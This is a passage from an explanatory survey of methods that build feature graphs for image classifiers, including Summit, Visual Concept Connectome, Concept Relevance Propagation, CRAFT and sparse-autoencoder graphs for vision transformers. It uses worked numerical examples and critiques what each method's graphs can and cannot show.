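The training photographs confirm that hands and tench occur together in the data, and the lionfish example makes it unlikely that Summit finds people-related features for every fish. The team wrote that GoogLeNet's "tench" prediction depends on the "hands holding fish" feature, but Summit's graphs can't show whether that feature raises the score for "tench", lowers it or leaves it unchanged, because they stop at the last group of convolutional layers and have no edges to the class logit. The graph worked well for finding a hypothesis worth testing, and covering the hands in the photographs or ablating the channel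 would test it directly.

### What the counts miss

Summit leaves out almost all inhibition. GoogLeNet's activations are never negative, so an input with only negative weights cannot have an influence above zero. It will not reach the top five as long as five other inputs excite the channel anywhere in the image. In the toy car detector above, the window's +2 in the top row would count and its −1 in the bottom row would not. The missing inhibition can be an essential part of a computation. Olah and colleagues traced two pathways in GoogLeNet over three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and found that each inhibits the other before a later unit responds to both orientations. A Summit graph could show the two pathways but not the inhibition between them.

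The counts also don't record where in an image each feature appeared. Summit takes the maximum of each input separately, so the wheel detector's strongest contribution may come from one end of a street and the window detector's from the other, at places where the car detector does not fire. As the paper describes the procedure, Summit records five inputs even for a channel that did not respond to the image. Because Summit adds up links from different images, a graph can also contain a path that did not occur in any single image. If half the photographs supply the link from A to B and the other half the link from B to C, the graph shows a continuous route from A to C.

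Summit's main weakness for explaining why one class beat another is probably that it counts what is active in a class without subtracting what is active across classes. In an extreme case, Hohman and colleagues found five channels in two early layers that responded strongly whatever the class, including one that detects the frame of the image. These channels appeared as important features in many graphs, so the team excluded them by hand and regenerated all the graphs. That removes the frame detector, but a general fur detector would still appear in the graph of every furry animal.

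To see which features separate two classes, a viewer has to compare their graphs, as the same team did for black bears and brown bears. The two graphs share many features in mixed4c and branch closer to the output into detectors for black or brown fur and faces. The team found this by taking the intersection of the graphs, but the interface shows only one graph at a time. For example, a bear-face channel might be selected in 90% of the images of both classes, and a black-fur channel in 60% of the black bear images and 5% of the brown bear images. Summit would draw the face larger than the fur, although the face doesn't help separate the two classes. Ranking channels by the difference between classes would put the fur first, because its difference is 55 percentage points and the face's is zero.

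Comparing the activation counts of whole classes can still be informative. The team found that "horsecart" most resembled machines such as harvesters and snowplows in the early layers, animals such as bison and oxen in the middle layers, and machines again near the output. The graph for "horsecart" contained spoked wheels, horse hips and, in later layers, horses with saddles and gear.

### Clustering pieces of images into concepts

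Summit is also affected by polysemanticity, because its units are channels. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) avoids this by using patterns across all the channels of a layer. The name comes from neuroscience, where a connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. The method works on vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, and it needs only 50 images of a class and a choice of layers.

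For the class "tow truck", for example, the procedure starts at the highest chosen layer and groups neighbouring positions with similar activations within each photograph. This might separate the truck from the road behind it. In the next layer down, it divides each segment again, perhaps into wheels and bodywork, and it continues down to the lowest layer. It chooses the number of segments using a standard measure of how well clusters separate. Working from the top down ensures that every small segment lies inside a larger one, and the segments end up smaller in the early layers, where units respond to smaller areas.

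The next stage groups segments into concepts. The method cuts out each segment, sets everything around it to zero, enlarges it to the size of a normal input and runs it through the network again. This stops the surroundings from affecting the result, but the segments on their blank backgrounds look quite unlike the network's training photographs. The method then averages the activations over all positions to get one list of numbers per segment. The k-means algorithm sorts the segments from all 50 photographs into 25 clusters by the similarity of these lists, and the method discards clusters that are too small. Each remaining cluster is a concept. A viewer sees up to four sample segments from each concept and has to work out a name for it.

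To link two concepts, say "wheel" in layer 8 and "wheel on the road" in layer 9, the method first trains a linear classifier to tell wheel segments from random images by their activations in layer 8. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary points towards wheels. This is the concept vector. For each segment in the "wheel on the road" cluster, the method then uses a gradient to work out whether a small step along the concept vector in layer 8 would bring the activations in layer 9 closer to the centre of that cluster. The edge weight is the share of segments for which it would:

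edge (A → B) = segments of B that move closer to B's centre ÷ all segments of B

If 40 out of 50 segments move closer, the edge has a weight of 0.8. (This follows Kowal and colleagues' explanation, but their printed formula uses the slope of the distance, which is negative when a segment moves closer, so the sign appears to be reversed.) The method repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and drops edges whose weight can't be distinguished from 0.5, the value expected if the steps had no consistent effect. For the final link, it checks whether the step would raise the class's logit, so these graphs, unlike Summit's, reach the class score.

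The tow-truck graph covers all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older network. Near the input, oriented patterns and the colour brown combine into a green-and-brown oriented pattern. Deeper in the network, wheels and patches of asphalt combine into "wheel on the road". In the last layer, features of both the tow truck and its surroundings, such as the road, trees, people or the car on the hook, have strong links to the class. As with the tench, the context appears to matter, and here the graph includes an estimate of its effect on the logit. Building a graph of all layers took about 36 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 15 minutes for four layers.

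The method finds concepts separately for each class, so the wheels of a tow truck and the wheels of a tricycle are different units. Kowal and colleagues worked around this when a ResNet-50 mistook a tricycle for a rickshaw. They built a graph for each class and matched every segment of the photograph to the nearest concept in either graph. The wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the background and the folding hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second of four layers onwards. The hood is a plausible cause of the mistake, but the match only measures similarity. Testing the cause would require removing the hood from the photograph and checking whether the label changes.

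### What a line between two features means

The three methods can disagree about the same pair of features without any of them being wrong:

| Method | What an edge from "wheel" to "car" means | Images it depends on | How it shows inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How much a wheel response at each position raises or lowers the input to the car detector | None, except through the pictures used as labels | Negative weights |
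| Summit | The number of images in which the wheel detector was among the car detector's five strongest inputs | All images of one class | Hardly at all |
| Visual Concept Connectome | The share of car segments that a small step towards "wheel" would bring closer to the "car" concept | 50 images of one class, plus random images | Edge weights below 0.5 |

A line in a weight graph shows how one feature could affect another, while Summit and the Connectome show how features tend to affect each other in images of one class. They therefore leave out links that aren't used for that class, but they also depend on how the images were photographed. A new set of underwater tench photographs wouldn't change the weights but could change the other two graphs considerably.

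Neither Summit's counts nor the Connectome's shares measure the size of an effect. In the Connectome, a concept that shifts 45 of 50 segments slightly in the right direction gets a heavier edge than one that shifts 30 of them a lot. However, Kowal and colleagues found that concepts with heavier paths to a class tended to go with higher logits for that class.

Inhibition is also easy to overlook in a Connectome, even though the edge weights record it. A weight below 0.5 means that the earlier concept usually pushes activations away from the later one. In the earliest of four layers of a ResNet-50, the average weight was 0.41, so some edges must be below 0.5, and the team reports that every edge it shows differs significantly from 0.5. But the display uses darker lines for higher weights, so an edge of 0.1, which marks consistent inhibition, appears as a faint line that most viewers would probably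 take for weak support.

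## How is a single prediction traced back through a convolutional network?

A Connectome of the class "tow truck" can show that wheels tend to support that class, but not whether they mattered in one photograph. To find out, a researcher has to follow the numbers that the network computed for that photograph. The researcher can start at the logit of a class and divide it, layer by layer, among the units that produced it, or start from the units that responded strongly and follow their effects towards the output.

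### Sharing out a logit

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from the class. Their method, CRP for short, extends an older one called Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which treats the logit as an amount of "relevance" and passes it backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

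relevance passed from B to A = (contribution of A to B ÷ sum of all contributions to B) × relevance of B

The contribution of unit A to unit B in the layer above is A's activation times the weight between them. A's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the layer above. Because each unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, the relevance in every layer adds up to the logit.

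Suppose the logit for "Labrador retriever" is 6, to which an ear channel contributed 4, a fur channel 3 and a stripes channel −1. These contributions are also the channels' relevances. If the ear channel received 6 from a curve channel and 2 from an edge channel, it passes three quarters of its relevance to the first and one quarter to the second. If fur drew twice as much on texture as on edges, and stripes drew only on edges, the lower layer receives:

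| Lower channel | Through ear | Through fur | Through stripes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Texture | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Edge | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |

The older method keeps only the last column, which hides that edges counted for the class through ears and fur, and against it through stripes. CRP can compute each column separately. For the ear column, it sets the relevance of fur and stripes to zero and continues backwards with the ear channel alone. Continuing to the pixels produces a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to "Labrador retriever" through the ear channel. Its values add up to 4, the channel's share of the logit.

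A researcher can also keep several channels. If two channels are in the same layer, the heatmap includes relevance that passed through either of them. If they are in different layers, it includes only relevance that passed through both.

The masking is more novel than the rule. In a network made only of weighted sums and cut-offs at zero, the basic rule gives the same numbers as activation times slope. It can also be unstable. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, a unit with a relevance of 1 passes 50 to the first and −49 to the second. Achtibat and colleagues therefore use modified rules in different parts of the network, so a channel's share depends partly on which rules they chose. Even though the shares add up, removing the ear channel would not necessarily lower the logit by 4.

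### A heatmap for each channel

In one of the team's examples, a VGG-16 network classified a photograph as "Green Anole", a kind of lizard. The team ranked the channels of a late layer by relevance and computed a separate heatmap for each of the top ones, which a single heatmap for the class would have merged. Channel 469 responded to the lizard's legs and head, and channel 89, which detects dark spots with bright borders, responded to its eye. Channel 88 detected a stone wall, and channel 35 detected green vegetation. Channel 71 detected a grainy texture that appears both on the wall and on the lizard's scales.

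The team also combined the channels in one picture. They divided the photograph into small regions of similar pixels, added up each channel's relevance within each region, and coloured the region by the channel with the highest total. A pattern of dots shows the channel with the second-highest total. They call this a concept atlas, after the activation atlas, although it covers only one photograph.

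The totals help readers avoid judging a feature's contribution by how bright it looks in a heatmap. In another example, a dog's eye is the brightest part of the heatmap for "dog", but the fur channel contributed more to the class. The eye looks brighter because its relevance is concentrated in a few pixels, while the fur's is spread over much of the image.

Relevance can also distinguish channels that respond to the same thing. Four channels in one layer responded to the buttons of a remote control. For the class "remote control", the two that represent round buttons had positive relevance, one that represents keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For a photograph of a laptop and the class "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed. A semantic dictionary would have shown all four channels responding strongly to buttons in both photographs.

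Each of these traces starts from one logit, so a viewer who wants to know why one class scored higher than another has to trace both logits and compare the results.

### From heatmaps to a graph

To turn the heatmaps into a graph, the team repeats the masking. They choose a channel, keep only its relevance, and pass it back one layer. Adding up what each lower channel receives over all positions gives the strength of each link:

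edge (B → A) = Σ over positions of the relevance passed from B to A

They keep the lower channels with the highest sums and repeat the process for each one. Every node then has its own heatmap of the relevance that reached the pixels through that channel and the chosen channels above it.

Achtibat and colleagues draw such a graph for a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, again in a VGG-16. The graph starts at channel 102, which they labelled "animal on branch", and follows its relevance for the class "Bee Eater" through two earlier layers. Some channels in those layers concern the branch, such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and others concern the plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". Wider edges represent larger shares of the relevance.

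This link connects features that look nothing alike, and it is specific to one prediction. In a photograph of a squirrel on a fence, the same channel might have relied on fur instead of feathers. The graph shows only the two strongest inputs at each step, so viewers need to check the printed percentages to see how much of the relevance those inputs account for. Without the percentages, a channel with hundreds of small inputs could look simple.

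### Choosing examples by relevance

The nodes also have to be illustrated, and the images that activate a channel most strongly may not show what the network uses it for. Achtibat and colleagues therefore rank images by the channel's relevance to a prediction. One VGG-16 channel responded most strongly to brightly coloured vehicles and coarsely patterned vegetables, but the images for which it was most relevant were mostly grey and showed alligators, crocodiles and limousines. It had 5.1% of its layer's total relevance in the top alligator image, the second-highest share, but 0.8% in the ambulance image that activated it most, where it ranked 27th.

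The team found another channel by examining a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images that activated it most showed thin white lines such as whiskers and spider webs, but the most relevant ones mostly showed lettering. Photographs of safes, mops, screws and several other classes carried similar watermarks, which the network used as evidence. When the team switched off the 20 channels most relevant at the watermark, the network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive.

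Examples chosen this way may show only one use of a polysemantic channel. The team partly addresses this by selecting examples separately for each class. For one channel, the examples for "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen" show berries, stripes and the fleshy parts of a hen's head, all of them red.

### Splitting a late concept into earlier ones

CRP's graphs use channels as units, and channels can be polysemantic. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses learned directions instead. It collects the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It then crops these images, enlarges the crops to the normal input size and records a layer's activations, averaged over positions. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds a small set of concepts whose mixtures approximate the activations of all the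 crops.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied the same mathematics to the positions in a single photograph, so its groups could not carry over to other photographs. CRAFT derives its concepts from many images and keeps them fixed, so it only has to calculate how much of each concept a new photograph contains. For "chain saw", the concepts seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

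By the end of the network, all images of a class should have similar representations, so one concept near the output may combine several that a person would want to see separately. To connect layers, the method takes a concept that is hard to interpret, selects the 10% of crops where it is most present, and repeats the factorisation on those crops in an earlier layer. This gives sub-concepts, which can be split again. The team shows such a hierarchy for the class "parachute".

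Fel and colleagues measure how much each concept matters to the class using total Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in an output comes from varying one input, including its interactions with the others. They also produce a heatmap for each concept. In a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel", the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants. The team suggests the network mistook the spacesuit for the clothes people wear to shovel snow.

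However, the recursive step does not assign a strength to the link between a concept and its sub-concepts. It only finds what the selected crops contain in an earlier layer. If most crops with a parachute canopy also contain sky, "sky" could appear as a sub-concept even if the network did not use it to compute the canopy concept. The hierarchy is therefore closer to a list of possible contributors to a concept than to a trace of how the network computed it. Finding how much each one contributed would require a measure like CRP's or an ablation.

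### One circuit from a few examples

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, measure the links but don't begin at a class. A researcher supplies some images with something in common, such as cars, and the method finds a set of units that influence each other strongly on those images. For every pair of channels in neighbouring layers, it computes:

attribution (A → B) = size of A's activation × slope of B's overall response with respect to A

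The method averages attribution over the examples, then selects a fixed number of channels per layer. It starts in the earliest layer with the channel or channels that have the most attribution to the whole next layer. It then sweeps back and forth through the layers, each time choosing the channels with the strongest links to those already selected in adjacent layers.

Suppose the method selects one channel per layer. P has attributions of 4 to R and 3 to S, while Q has 6 to R and none to S. The method starts with P because its total is higher, 7 against 6, and picks R as P's strongest partner. On the way back, it replaces P with Q because Q is R's strongest input. The next sweep changes nothing, so the method stops.

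The method recovered the car detector from *Zoom In*, together with its window, body and wheel inputs, using 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars and five channels in each of three GoogLeNet layers. It also found other car-related channels that the earlier, manual analysis had not included. But it tends to leave out inhibition because it selects the highest attributions.

To study how known concepts combine, the team built a dataset of images that each show two photographs on a plain background, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, and retrained GoogLeNet to recognise 20 such pairs as classes. The circuit for "tabby-pajama" consisted largely of channels from the separate tabby and pyjama circuits. When the team removed the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it became about equally likely to choose any of the classes with a loafer.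 This suggests that the circuit represented sports cars and little else. However, the network had been trained on classes made of exactly these parts, so ordinary classes may not separate into parts as cleanly.

The researcher has to decide how many channels from each layer to include in the circuit, which Rajaram and colleagues consider the main limitation. The method also returns a single circuit for everything the examples share. If all the cars in the examples are on roads, road detectors may join the circuit, and the graph doesn't mark them as a separate feature.

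### Many circuits from one image

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) tried to separate such features in *Granular Concept Circuits*. Their method can work from a single image and builds a circuit from each of many starting units.

A channel becomes a starting unit if its activation for the image is in the top 1% of its own activations across the dataset, so channels whose activations are generally small can qualify too. Loosening the limit to 10% yields more circuits, but some of them may be less relevant to the image.

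The method then looks for links to the next layer. It sets the starting channel A to zero, recomputes that layer, and measures how far each channel B falls:

drop (A → B) = max(0, activation of B − activation of B with A at zero)

sensitivity (A → B) = drop (A → B) ÷ sum of A's drops over the layer

If three channels fall by 6, 3 and 1 and a fourth rises by 2, the four scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A inhibited the fourth channel, and the method discards that link.

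This test can show that a unit needs each of several inputs, which CRP's proportional shares don't show. If a car unit fires only when it has both windows and wheels, setting either input to zero silences the unit completely, whereas CRP divides the credit between them. Zeroing one channel at a time can't show what happens when several are removed together, but Kwon and colleagues accept this limit because the number of combinations doubles with every additional channel.

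Many scores are small, so the method keeps only unusually high ones. It sets the cutoff with the peaks-over-threshold technique from extreme value statistics, which models the upper tail of a distribution. The team recommends starting the tail between the 90th and 95th percentiles.

A link also has to pass a second test, because channels can affect each other strongly without appearing to have anything in common. For this, the method compares the images that activate each channel most:

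overlap (A → B) = number of top images that A and B share ÷ number of A's top images

If A and B share 20 of A's 50 top images, the score is 0.4. The method keeps the link if the score is at least the average for all channels in B's layer. Each channel that passes both tests becomes the next A, and the search continues until no link qualifies.

The result is a flow diagram in which the thickness of each band represents a sensitivity score. Four cropped dataset examples identify each channel, with the less active areas darkened. The scores from each channel are shares of that channel's own effect, so bands from different channels are not directly comparable. A thick band can represent a small change if its channel had little effect overall.

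For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in a ResNet-50. The published diagram shows three, which the team labelled by hand as sky background, flags and clock. Red outlines on the photograph mark where the starting unit of each circuit responded. The diagram shows that the network registered these as separate features and how each one developed over several layers. It doesn't show which of them, if any, raised the logit for "scoreboard". Three circuits are also too few to judge how readable the other 14 are.

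### Backwards from the class or forwards from active units

CRP works backward from the chosen class's logit, so every node in its graph has an estimated share in that logit. It is fast, since computing a heatmap takes about as long as one backward pass. Its graphs leave out features that the network detected but did not use for that class.

Tracing back from active units recovers features that a trace from a class logit can miss. This let Kwon and colleagues look for circuits shared by images of different classes. They found a radiating pattern common to a daisy and a peacock, and a wheel feature common to tanks, minibuses and moving vans. A trace from the "daisy" logit would not necessarily reveal the connection to peacocks.

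Some of these circuits may be irrelevant to the classification, because each channel's limit is set so that 1% of all images exceed it, whether or not the channel affects their classes. For example, the ambulance strongly activated a channel that ranked only 27th in relevance. Rajaram and colleagues also found that their circuits differed considerably from the most active channels, and that cutting the most active channels affected the output less than cutting the circuits did. A forward search can also run out of qualifying links before it reaches the last layer, which leaves the diagram with no path to the class.

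Kwon and colleagues close part of this gap by also measuring how each circuit affects the output. A ResNet-50 had labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as "soccer ball". The team built the circuits for the network's last block, set the units in each circuit to zero or doubled them, and measured the change in the logit for "schipperke". That logit rose most when they suppressed a circuit whose pictures resembled soccer balls, or amplified one related to schipperkes. These measurements distinguish the circuits that affected the decision from those that were merely active. The scoreboard diagram would be much more informative if it included measurements like these.

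The method of Rajaram and colleagues traces in both directions but never uses a logit, so its car circuit traces the concept "car" rather than a decision. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) instead selects links in vision transformers by replacing activations and checking the effect on the class decision.

### Combinations of features that look different

The overlap test is the most questionable part of Granular Concept Circuits. Kwon and colleagues introduced it to remove "spurious" links, but a link that reaches this test has already shown an effect, because zeroing A lowered B. A link that fails the test lacks an obvious meaning for a person who compares the pictures.

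Networks often build a feature from parts that look different from each other and from the result. A wheel detector's top images might be close-ups of bicycle wheels, while a car detector's show whole cars. A curve detector can feed a dog-head detector without sharing any top images with it. In the bee-eater graph, horizontal wood and colourful feathers both feed "animal on branch", and an overlap test might well remove one of them. The test can also reject genuine links to polysemantic units. If B responds to cats and cars but its top images are all cats, a genuine link from "wheel" will fail the test.

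The published circuits fit this concern. In a peacock image, broad blue tones lead to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. In a cauliflower image, round patterns lead to round objects. In both cases, features become more specific rather than combining with different features to form a new one. This may be partly because of how the examples were selected and because each circuit starts from one unit, but the overlap test also favours this outcome.

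How many links are removed depends on the threshold. The threshold is the average overlap, which may be low in a layer where most channels share no top images with A. If the average is 0.01 and each channel has 50 top images, a single shared image gives an overlap of 0.02, which is enough to pass. A link with no shared images fails whenever the average is above zero, however large its effect. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that too high a threshold could remove valid connections, especially in models with many polysemantic units, and chose the average as a compromise.

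A display could avoid the compromise by keeping the links that fail the overlap test and drawing them in another colour. The viewer would then see that wheels strongly affect the car unit even though their top images differ, and could decide whether the connection makes sense. The diagram would be more crowded, but a missing band would mean only that one channel had little effect on the next, whereas now it can also mean that their top images did not match.

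## How are feature graphs made for vision transformers?

Channels make reasonable nodes for a convolutional network because many of them have one main meaning, and each combines inputs from a small neighbourhood through fixed weights. Neurons in vision transformers are more often polysemantic, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. Which patches exchange information through attention also depends on the image, so a vision transformer has no fixed grid of weights like the one that places windows above wheels.

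The number of tokens in an image adds to the difficulty. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) estimates that feature graphs for language models usually cover prompts of 10 to 20 tokens. An image often has about 200, so a graph that kept every feature separate at every position would have far too many links to read.

### Sparse autoencoders

To get units with clearer meanings, researchers replace the neurons with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the simplest version on DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels. An encoder turns the state x of a token into a longer list of feature activations z, and a decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

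z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the constants b come from training, which minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sum of the activations in z

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction and the sum penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each token from few features. This autoencoder had 12,288 features, eight times as many as there are numbers in x. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the token.

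For example, suppose that x has two numbers and the decoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for green, (0, 1) for round and (0.8, 0.6) for green apple. It can rebuild the state (4, 3) exactly as 4 times green plus 3 times round, or as 5 times green apple. The activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the green apple feature. This preference helps to produce features that a person can label, but it also means that an autoencoder may use a single "green apple" feature where the network still holds colour and shape separately.

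The residual replacement model uses a variant called TopK, which has no penalty on activity and simply keeps the k largest activations:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The team trained a separate autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer of three transformers: DINOv2, CLIP (which was trained to match images with captions), and a classifier trained on labelled images. They chose settings that left less than 15% of the variation in the tokens unexplained. The unexplained part, x − x̂, stays in the graph as an error node in each layer.

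These features need different pictures from the ones used for GoogLeNet. An early feature may respond to a single patch, so viewers can learn little about it from a whole photograph. The team therefore showed the patches and images that activated each feature most, along with the images' classes, and used these to label 6,600 features by hand. One feature in the earliest layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a patch. A feature five layers later responds to the foreheads of many animals. Other features respond to a position, such as one row or column of the image, whatever it contains.

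The early steps of a feature graph have to come from the patches, because Olson and colleagues found that the class token held practically no information about the image in the early layers of DINOv2. In later layers, the class token had features for whole groups of classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Olson and colleagues did not link these features to each other.

### Linking features in the residual stream

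The residual replacement model supplies the links. Its nodes are the features of every layer, each averaged over all tokens, and its edges connect neighbouring layers. The strength of an edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

importance (u → d) = slope of m with respect to d × slope of d with respect to u × (u − typical u)

Here m is the logit of the chosen class minus the mean logit of all classes, and "typical u" is the feature's median activation over the dataset. If u is 5, its median is 1, the slope of d is 0.5 and the slope of m is 2, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 4. By this estimate, u raised the class score by 4 through its effect on d.

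One subtraction gives an importance of zero to any feature that responds equally to every image, which would have kept the frame detector out of Summit's graphs. The other does the same for any feature that raises the logits of all classes by the same amount.

The method starts in the last layer, where it selects the k features that contributed most to the class score. In the layer before, it adds up the weights of each feature's edges to the features already selected and keeps the k features with the highest sums. It repeats this step back to the earliest layer. Suppose feature P has an importance of 5 through selected features and 1 through others, while Q has 2 and 7. Q has the higher total importance, 9 against 6, but the method picks P over Q because it counts only importance through selected features. Features that lowered the class score rank last by this rule, so a small graph will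 mostly show features that raised it.

Computing the edges separately for every token would be too slow. The graph uses only totals over tokens, so the team rearranged the calculation to get them directly. This made it about 200 times faster, and it now takes a few seconds per image.

Attention and normalisation also make the slopes noisy in vision transformers, so the team adapted an existing correction, LibraGrad, which removes or rescales some of the backward paths used to calculate the slopes. This is meant to make the contributions add up to the output, apart from a term for the network's constants. Normalisation can prevent this. For example, the autoencoder subtracts the mean of its input and divides by the standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (−1, 1). Because doubling the input doesn't change the result, multiplying each input by its slope and adding the products always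 gives zero. The team avoided this by treating the standard deviation as a fixed number.

In ablation tests, the correction made the graphs up to 1.6 times more faithful. The correction is still a choice, like the modified rules in CRP, and a different one could change the width of the same edge. The graphs also leave out the constants' term, which reflects interactions between features.

### The "Granny Smith" graph

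The main example is a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, classified by the supervised transformer with 16-pixel patches. The graph has only three features per layer. From layer 0 to layer 5, it consists mainly of features for green. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6, and by layer 8 they respond specifically to round fruits. Layer 9 contains a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths. This feature continues to the last layer, where it contributes most to the class.

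Many edges don't represent a new step. When the team compared the directions of features in neighbouring layers, they found that the graph always included each feature's closest match in the next layer, and that the strongest edges usually led to these matches. An edge from "green" in layer 1 to "green" in layer 2 mostly means that the residual stream carried the feature forward. A viewer who counted every edge as a reasoning step would overestimate how much the network did with the colour.

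The exceptions show where a new feature may have formed. Two features in layer 3 contribute with similar strength to one in layer 4. Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with that of the later feature (1 would mean the same direction), and the combination of the two has a similarity of 0.62. The team takes this as a sign that the later feature combines both. The evidence is modest, because another layer 3 feature is more similar on its own, at 0.68.

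The more important exception is between layers 8 and 9, where the Granny Smith feature appears. The team found that the error node, which represents activity the autoencoder could not express as features, seemed to play a significant part in forming features there. Given the graph's edges, the green and round features probably contributed to the Granny Smith feature, but they may not fully explain it. Ablating the green features and measuring how much the Granny Smith feature's activation falls would help to settle this.

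Other graphs show clearer combinations of parts. For a tabby cat, features for whiskers and a cat's eye in layer 8 feed into a feature for a cat's face in layer 9, which feeds into a feature for tabby cats along with features for stripes and fur. The method can also explain a single feature if the researcher replaces the class score m with that feature's activation. For a curve detector in layer 3, this gives a path from colour contrasts to lines to curves, much like the one researchers had found in GoogLeNet.

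### Graphs of images from the same class

The team also compared graphs of different photographs, with 100 features per layer, to see whether images of one class use the same features. They used the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the sum of the two graphs' feature counts. Two sets of 100 with 40 in common score 0.4. Some overlap would occur by chance, so they subtracted the score expected for random sets. In a layer of 3,000 features, this chance score would be about 0.03.

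The adjusted score rose in the later layers of all three transformers for pairs of images from the same class, but stayed low for pairs from different classes. This fits the Granny Smith graph, where general colour features are followed by a class-specific one. Two photographs of Granny Smiths on different backgrounds can have different early features but the same late ones.

Part of the rise may come from how the graphs are made. Both Granny Smith graphs start from the same logit, which favours selecting the same late features, while graphs of different classes start from different logits. Tracing an apple and a pineapple from the same logit would show how large this effect is. The team warns against averaging a class's graphs into one, because images with the same label can rely on different paths.

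### Building the links into the weights

Sparse autoencoders describe what each layer holds, so the links between their features have to come from slopes measured on particular images. Chen and colleagues wanted links that exist before any image comes in. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the transformer's MLPs. Its features read the input of the MLP in their own layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones:

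z(l) = φ(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ over l′ from 1 to l [W_dec(l′ → l) z(l′)]

Here x(l) is the input of the MLP in layer l, and ŷ(l) is the estimate of its output. The function φ sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training reduces the error over all layers together and penalises feature activity. A feature in layer 2 can contribute directly to the MLP output in layer 9, so the graph should need fewer copies of a feature such as "green" in the layers between them.

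The team chose 6,144 features per layer, with about 35 active at once. More active features would have reproduced the MLPs better, but each would have been less likely to have a single meaning. The team chose these settings using one CLIP model and kept them for the others.

Once training ends, the weights give a link between any feature s and a later feature t:

weight (s → t) = (sum of what s writes in the layers between them) · (what t reads)

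The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If s writes (1, 0) in one layer and (1, 1) in another, the sum is (2, 1). If t reads (2, −1), the weight is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. Like the expanded weights for GoogLeNet, this weight follows a path through the network and doesn't depend on the activations a particular image produces along it.

All features share the residual stream, however, so s can write in a direction that t happens to read even if the two never occur together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by how often both are active:

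adjusted weight (s → t) = share of cases in which s and t are both active × weight (s → t)

Multiplying the weight between two features by how often they are active together gives an adjusted weight. A weight of 3 between features active together in 1% of cases becomes 0.03. A weight of 1 between features active together in 20% of cases becomes 0.2, so it ranks higher. In an ablation test, features chosen by the adjusted weight mattered more to accuracy than features chosen by the original weight or the co-activation rate alone.

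The team calls the resulting graph input-invariant, which is only partly true. The weights no longer depend on images once the transcoder is trained, but the share of joint activity depends on the dataset. Multiplying the weights by this share can also hide shortcuts. The team searches for shortcuts by looking for strong links from features that seldom accompany a class, such as the link from graffiti to "freight car", and the multiplication makes these links look weak. Displaying both numbers would avoid this.

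The full graph is too large to read. To draw the part for one class, the method runs images of that class through the model and picks the most active features in the last layer. It then adds the features most strongly linked to these, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Like Summit, it starts from the most active features rather than those that raised the class's logit.

Adding up the weights between whole layers gives a rough comparison of models. CLIP had many strong links among its deep layers, DINO (an earlier relative of DINOv2) had strong links mainly between shallow and middle layers, and the supervised classifier mostly linked adjacent layers. Chen and colleagues connect these patterns to what each model is good at, such as CLIP's ability to generalise. That explanation is a guess, because the comparison included only one model of each kind and the models were trained on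 different data.

### The "School Bus" graph

For a single photograph, Chen and colleagues again multiply activation by slope, here the slope of the later feature t with respect to the earlier feature s, and add the results for all positions.

A feature graph is made by selecting the features that account for most of the contribution to the logits, and then the edges that most influence those features. In one example, a CLIP model processes an image of a school bus. The graph begins with colours and textures, such as "blue" and "grid", continues with parts such as wheels and windows, and ends with "working vehicle" and "school bus". Thicker lines mark more important edges.

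A thick line in the school-bus graph means that one feature strongly activated another, but whether that helped the class depends on the rest of the path. Edges in the "Granny Smith" graph also include the second feature's effect on the class score. In the earlier numerical example, u had an activation of 5 and the slope of d was 0.5. Chen's formula gives that edge a strength of 2.5, regardless of how d affects the class score. The residual replacement model gives it a strength of 4 because it includes that effect, and the edge would have a strength of zero if d had no effect on the score.

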